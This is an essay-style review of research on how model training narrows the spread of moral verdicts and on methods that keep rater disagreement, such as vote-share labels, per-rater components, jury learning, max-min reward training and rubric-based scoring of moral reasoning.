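Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People made the less common choice 17.3% of the time. Eight models, each asked the questions 60 times, did so between 0.24% and 6.19% of the time. The models also rarely chose a coin flip when offered one.

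This compares many people with one model asked many times. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study also mostly repeated their own usual answers, even on controversial pairs, so a model that rarely changes its answer is more like a single decisive person than a population. Dickerson and colleagues reply, in effect, that hospitals and other users would consult one model repeatedly, so its consistency would replace the variety of many human judges.

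Neither study isolates reward training as the cause, because both tested finished models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) has the same limitation. It tested 22 models on ambiguous dilemmas and found that newer models from most developers refused more firmly to break a moral rule than older ones, whereas a 2023 study of the original dilemmas had found models more uncertain. Besides their rewards, newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and many other ways.

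### Before and after training

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model before and after a stage of training. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports such a test for a model that learned from its own judgments of moral arguments. Swapping the order of the options reversed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. The share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

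When the researchers retold the same conflict from the other person's side, the model still tended to side with whoever was telling the story. It did this in 45% of cases before training and 44% after, so reward training made it more decisive but not more independent of the narrator. Four worked examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced reversals further than training did, to 2.1%. The reward in this study did not come from human raters who disagreed with each other.

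*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 family of open models through each stage of training, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the reasoning version, variety fell by 62% during supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to imitate answers from two other models. It fell by another 4% of the original amount during preference training, then recovered by 4% during reinforcement learning. In the version that answers directly, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%.

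Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the starting model kept 93% of its variety, even though their developers apparently used no penalty for drifting from it. This is evidence that reward maximisation does not cause most of the loss of variety. However, the rewards were for tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so most gave the models no reason to prefer one moral verdict over another. The loss could be large when a reward did favour a single answer. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety from the version that answers directly.

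*Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, generally established the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed. Later preference training rarely changed those values much. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compared models with and without fine-tuning for chat, and attributed two moral biases to that fine-tuning: a preference for inaction and a tendency to answer "no". The tendency to answer "no" can reverse a model's advice when someone rewords the question.

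Training a model to give answers people approve of may make it worse at predicting what people do, at least when they respond to one another over time. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models with versions trained on human preferences or similar signals. In games with repeated bargaining or negotiation, the original models were the better predictors of people's choices nearly ten times as often as the trained versions. The trained versions predicted better in one-shot games, where people more often behave as textbooks recommend.

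In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate how raters had split on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. On the most divided items, models trained to reason with checkable rewards gave better estimates than ordinary chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. In a sample of written reasoning, the reasoning models usually treated all raters as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took raters' different backgrounds into account. Most of these reasoning models had been trained to imitate a larger one, so the result doesn't separate the effect of rewards from that of imitation.

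None of these studies trained a model on moral verdicts from divided raters and measured how the model's own verdicts split before and after training. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same dilemmas, some to imitate the raters' individual answers and others to maximise the same raters' approval. If the argument about reward is right, the first group should keep roughly a 60 to 40 split and the second should lose it.

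## Methods that keep the disagreement in the signal

The simplest way to keep disagreement in training is to replace each majority label with the raters' vote shares, known as soft labels. A question that splits raters 60 to 40 is then labeled 0.6 and 0.4 instead of "yes", so the model learns to predict the split.

### Training on vote shares

For each item, the training penalty adds up the following quantity over the possible verdicts:

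−(share of raters giving the verdict) × log(predicted probability of the verdict)

If raters split 60 to 40, the penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model predicts those same proportions. If the model were trained only on the majority label, the penalty would keep falling as its predicted probability for that label approached 100%.

Lourie and colleagues trained the same language model on SCRUPLES with majority labels and with soft labels, which give each answer's share of the votes. They then scored its predictions against the vote shares on new items. On pairs of actions, the average penalty was 0.578 with majority labels and 0.570 with soft labels. A predictor given every item's label distribution would score about 0.495, so soft labels closed roughly a tenth of the gap. On the Reddit stories, they closed about a twentieth. Counting every vote as a separate training example removed the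 gain on the stories, probably because a few stories had thousands more votes than the rest.

A prediction of how raters will split can be used to estimate two of the three targets, a random rater's verdict and the majority's, but it contains no information about which side is correct.

Few researchers have trained language models to match a population's distribution of values, according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026). The paper's method combines several language models, each representing one community, and weights each by its community's share of the population, such as the share of Democrats or Republicans in the United States. The method works only if each model represents its community well, which the paper calls a strong assumption that is difficult to test.

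### Contested items and uncertain models

A model may predict a 50% chance of "wrong" because it has learned that people split evenly on such cases, or because it has learned nothing about how people judge them. An ordinary output layer produces the same number in both situations.

Lourie and colleagues separated the predicted vote share from the model's confidence in it with a Dirichlet-multinomial layer, which gives each verdict a positive number instead of a probability. A verdict's number divided by the total is its predicted share of the vote, and a larger total means more confidence in that prediction. If two verdicts get 1 and 1, the model predicts an even split but considers every other split equally plausible. If they get 50 and 50, it still predicts an even split, but with a 95% probability that the true share lies between 40% and 60%.

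Training uses the vote counts and penalises the model for assigning them a low probability. If three of five raters say yes, a prediction of 50 and 50 gives that result a probability of 31%, compared with 17% for a prediction of 1 and 1. If all five say yes, the probabilities are 3% and 17%. Confidently predicting an even split therefore lowers the penalty only on items where raters do split.

The layer performed about as well as soft labels on SCRUPLES. That comparison scored only the predicted shares, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence was justified. If the confidence is reliable, a developer could collect more training examples where the model is unsure and have it report disagreement where the item is contested. Like any method that uses only vote counts, the layer can't distinguish groups of raters with firm opposing views from raters who are each unsure.

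### A component for each rater

Vote shares also discard who voted which way. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by giving each rater a separate output layer on top of a shared language model. They tested this on 27,665 social media posts, each checked for hate speech by about three of 18 raters.

A vote among the 18 predicted verdicts predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. One possible reason is that majority labels are inconsistent when different people rate similar posts, so the same phrase can count as hateful in one post and harmless in another. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and scored only 53.5, since each learned from one person's ratings. On a second dataset, the method beat majority-label training on only two of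 six emotions.

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, applied the idea to Hoover and colleagues' tweet dataset, where raters had identified moral language rather than judged acts. (They count 23 raters in the data, whereas Hoover and colleagues reported 13.) The simpler version of their "Annotator Layer" adds three numbers per rater, for that person's tendency to mark a moral concern as upheld, violated or absent. The fuller version has 771 numbers per rater and can learn that someone responds unusually to particular kinds of text.

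The average F1 for predicting individual raters' labels rose from 62.6 without the layer to 66.8 with the simpler version and 72.8 with the fuller one. The prediction ceiling calculated earlier doesn't apply to these models, because it assumes the rater's identity is unknown and they receive it as an input. Some of the improvement comes from raters' labelling habits rather than their moral outlook, though. The simpler version performed about as well with a count of how often each rater used each label in place of its learned numbers.

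The fuller version is better than the simpler one at predicting a known rater, but worse at predicting the combined label. When Ren and colleagues averaged the predictions for all 23 raters, the simpler version roughly matched a model trained on combined labels, while the fuller version did substantially worse. They attribute this to the many raters who never labelled the same topics, because averaging then requires the model to guess how people would respond to material unlike anything they had rated. Neither version has learned anything specific about a person who wasn't in the training data.

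A language model can predict a new person's labels without retraining if the prompt includes some of that person's past answers. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found this effective, and they also got competitive estimates of the share of raters choosing each label by pooling the individual predictions. Another method is to train one model component for each cluster of raters who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperformed both majority labels and a component per rater on several subjective language tasks, while using fewer resources.

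*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that Ignatev and colleagues entered. Its tasks included detecting irony and sarcasm, and it scored predictions of the label distribution separately from predictions of individual raters' answers. Separate scores are sensible because a system can predict the distribution exactly and still be wrong about many individual raters. If three of five raters say yes, and the system predicts three yeses but assigns them to raters at random, it gets about 48% of the individual answers wrong.

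### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict each rater's verdict, a developer can choose whose predicted verdicts count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for toxic comments, using 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The developer fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws juries of real raters who fit the description and predicts how each juror would score the comment. It averages the scores within each jury and reports the median jury's result. It also reports how often other juries of the same composition would have decided differently.

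The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings. It also predicted the combined ratings better, with an average error of 0.27 compared with the standard model's 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied by default, and they changed the classification of 14% of comments. The result shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better. Taking the median protects against bad predictions about a few jurors, but not against predictions that are wrong for a whole group.

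Jury learning predicts the majority judgment of an explicitly stated population. In the case of the bullying teacher, a school could reserve jury seats for students, parents and teachers, provided enough people from each group had rated similar dilemmas.

### Rewards with more than one score

Reward models can also represent disagreement. Distributional Preference Learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for hidden context, replaces an answer's single score with a range of possible scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* takes a similar approach and finds that the predicted scores form several separate peaks more often when raters disagree more. This is useful because an average score may not distinguish an answer that half the raters love and half hate from one that everybody finds mediocre.

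Comparisons alone don't fully determine the distribution of each answer's scores. If the scores for each answer follow a bell curve, multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by adding labels that roughly grade the quality of answers.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a small set of reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking, so that the share of functions that rank one answer above another matches the share of raters who do. The training data doesn't have to record which rater gave which answer. In the earlier example of the teacher with three options, no single set of scores could reproduce the votes, but two functions could, one for the 55% who rank reporting first and one for the 45% who rank a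 private talk first.

A policy still needs one objective to pursue. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) borrows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory and chooses the policy that maximises

(average reward of the worst-off group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

Suppose the first group values reporting at 1, a private talk at 0.5 and silence at 0, while the second values a private talk at 1, silence at 0.5 and reporting at 0. If we ignore the drift penalty, the best policy under this rule recommends reporting a third of the time and a private talk the rest of the time, which gives both groups an average of 0.67. A policy that maximised the average over all raters would always recommend a private talk, which gives the first group 0.5.

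Group size has no effect on the max-min policy, which would be the same if the second group were 1% of raters. This protects a small minority, but it also gives a fringe view as much weight as it would have if it were common. *MPO* (2025) relates the rule to a weighted average of the groups, with weights chosen to make the best achievable result as low as possible. In this example, the weights are two thirds for the first group and one third for the second, regardless of their sizes.

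The rule also needs scores that developers can compare between groups. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 0.5 to all of the second group's scores wouldn't change its predicted choices, but it would make the policy recommend reporting two thirds of the time instead of one third. Developers also need some way to identify the groups, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that preference datasets often lack the raters' identities. Even with this information, max-min training aims at fairness between groups, not at predicting a rater's judgment, identifying the majority's verdict or finding the correct answer.

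### Prompting with people's values

Dynamic Moral Profiling changes only the prompt. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduced it after finding that models' verdicts were too one-sided on divided Reddit dilemmas. The method extracts the values people mentioned when explaining their verdicts, such as autonomy or honesty, and estimates how common each value is for each topic. For every human verdict on a dilemma, it draws a profile of a few weighted values and prompts a model to judge the dilemma using that profile.

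The average difference between the models' and people's shares of "acceptable" verdicts was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best alternative. The paper reports this as a 64.3% improvement in alignment. The models' ten most common values made up 51% of all the values they mentioned, down from 82% but still well above the figure for people. Profiles based on the broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory produced no improvement.

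On the most divided dilemmas, the difference fell from 31 points to 5, but flipping a coin would also come within 10 points whenever the majority has 50% to 60% of the vote, apart from sampling error. The overall figure is better evidence, since a coin would be off by about 25 points on average over the whole dataset. However, the researchers estimated how common each value was from explanations of the same dilemmas they used for testing, so the method may do worse on new dilemmas.

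The method aims to match the population's label distribution across many separate answers. Someone who asks only once gets a verdict based on one randomly drawn set of values. The researchers suggest instead presenting several perspectives in a single answer, an approach known as Overton pluralism.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can also withhold a verdict when it predicts disagreement. In the hate speech study, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the variance among the 18 predicted verdicts, which can range from 0 to 0.25. The variance averaged 0.049 (roughly a 95 to 5 split) when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 (roughly 78 to 22) when it was wrong. They propose withholding a prediction when the variance is high, or passing the post to a human moderator.

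The benefit depends on the target. For example, in the hypothetical survey of 100 dilemmas, one judge might always give the majority verdict, while another gives it only on the 60 easy questions.

| Target | Accuracy on all 100 questions | Accuracy when answering only the 60 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| One random rater's verdict | 81% | 95% |
| The majority's verdict | 100% | 100% |
| The correct answer, if the majority is right only on easy questions | 60% | 100% |
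| The correct answer, if the majority is right only on hard questions | 40% | 0% |

Abstaining helps with correctness only if majorities are less reliable where people disagree more. It offers no protection against a prejudice that 95% of people share.

The predicted verdicts can also differ because the model has misunderstood the text. Every rater classified the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" as hate speech, but only 44% of the model's predicted verdicts matched. Human review would catch such a mistake, but if the question itself is hard, passing the item to one moderator replaces the model's verdict with that of a single rater.

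### Scoring the reasoning

Developers could also score the reasoning behind verdicts instead of the verdicts themselves. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' moral competence. Of these, 75% compare verdicts with a reference answer, while only 15% test whether a verdict falls within a reasonable range. They argue that a reference answer is the wrong standard because reasonable people can disagree on most complex moral questions.

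They would instead expect a model to avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, give adequate reasons, treat similar cases consistently and make understandable mistakes. They also propose collecting examples of good moral reasoning to train a verifier, which could supply the reward for training other models. This depends on good reasoning being easier to recognise than to produce.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the most developed attempt to score moral reasoning in this way. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes something that good reasoning should include or avoid, with a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. Another expert reviewed each scenario's list. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

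In one scenario, students in a chess program rely too heavily on an AI tutor but might do badly in an important tournament without it. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a summary of the project, describes how GPT-5 mini weighed independent thinking against the value of the AI's support, while Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning but ignored it in its conclusion. The 2025 models in the study met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about integrating competing considerations.

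To test whether the criteria favoured one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, were not significantly different, but a test of this size could miss a difference of several points. If the result holds up, training a policy on these criteria would do little to push it towards the majority's verdict, and a well-argued minority view could earn full marks.

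Such training could also favor long answers, which tend to meet more criteria. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a score corrected for length. A policy could also learn to mention every consideration without weighing any of them. The experts were mostly from Western countries, and 55% were from the United States. Handoko and colleagues propose using the criteria in training, but also call for similar studies in other cultures.

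*MoralReason* (2025) narrows the question further by training models to reason within one named ethical theory. On new scenarios, the models' score for following the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall benefit, and by 0.450 for deontology, which emphasises duties. Raters who disagree about the bullying teacher may well agree about what a utilitarian would recommend, but a developer still has to choose the theory.

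### Whether raters agree more on reasons

In Machidon and colleagues' study, raters agreed less on reasons than on verdicts, which suggests that scoring reasons would not avoid much of the disagreement. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755. They chose the same explanation for 73% of the justice items and 63% of the items about excuses. When they could select several moral principles for an excuse, the overlap between two raters' lists averaged only 0.27.

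Some, but not all, of this gap arises because two people are less likely to match by chance when choosing among four explanations than between two verdicts. For the excuses, raters' most common choice made up 38% of their answers, which puts chance agreement between about 0.27 and 0.35 and kappa between about 0.44 and 0.50. That is still well below the verdict kappa, although the verdict kappa covers all five parts of ETHICS.

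Two experts checking answers against the *MoReBench* criteria agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.75. But they were deciding whether an answer contained a given point, which is closer to classifying moral language than to judging what is right. Nobody has measured how similar two experts' independently written criteria would be. The high agreement could therefore mean only that one expert's view of good reasoning is easy for another to apply.

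### Who chooses the jury

Most of these methods represent several views without establishing which one to act on. Someone still has to choose the population whose votes are counted, the members of the jury, the groups that max-min training protects, the threshold for abstaining, or the experts who write the criteria. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that many applications ultimately need a single label. Snoswell and colleagues also object to combining people's judgments at all, because different ways of combining them give different results and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

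The jury's composition can decide every hard case. In the earlier example, two camps of 60 and 40 raters disagree only on the survey's hard questions. A jury of 12 in proportion to the population would have seven members from the larger camp and five from the smaller. Moving two seats to the smaller camp would reverse the verdicts on all 40 hard questions and leave the easy ones unchanged.

Gordon and colleagues reply that majority voting already involves choosing a jury. A developer who trains on majority labels has in effect chosen whoever the labelling company recruited, and may not know that anyone dissented. Jury learning requires the developer to specify the jurors and shows how they are likely to vote.

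This is a good argument against treating the majority label as neutral, but it doesn't show that the developer is entitled to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues' system could even make abuse easier, because it can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. A developer could use that feature to check how fragile a verdict is, but also to get a preferred one. Gordon and colleagues imagine a community whose members try out different juries and agree on one together, which would give the choice more legitimacy. People who lost the vote on a hard case could at least see who had been on the jury and argue for a different one.
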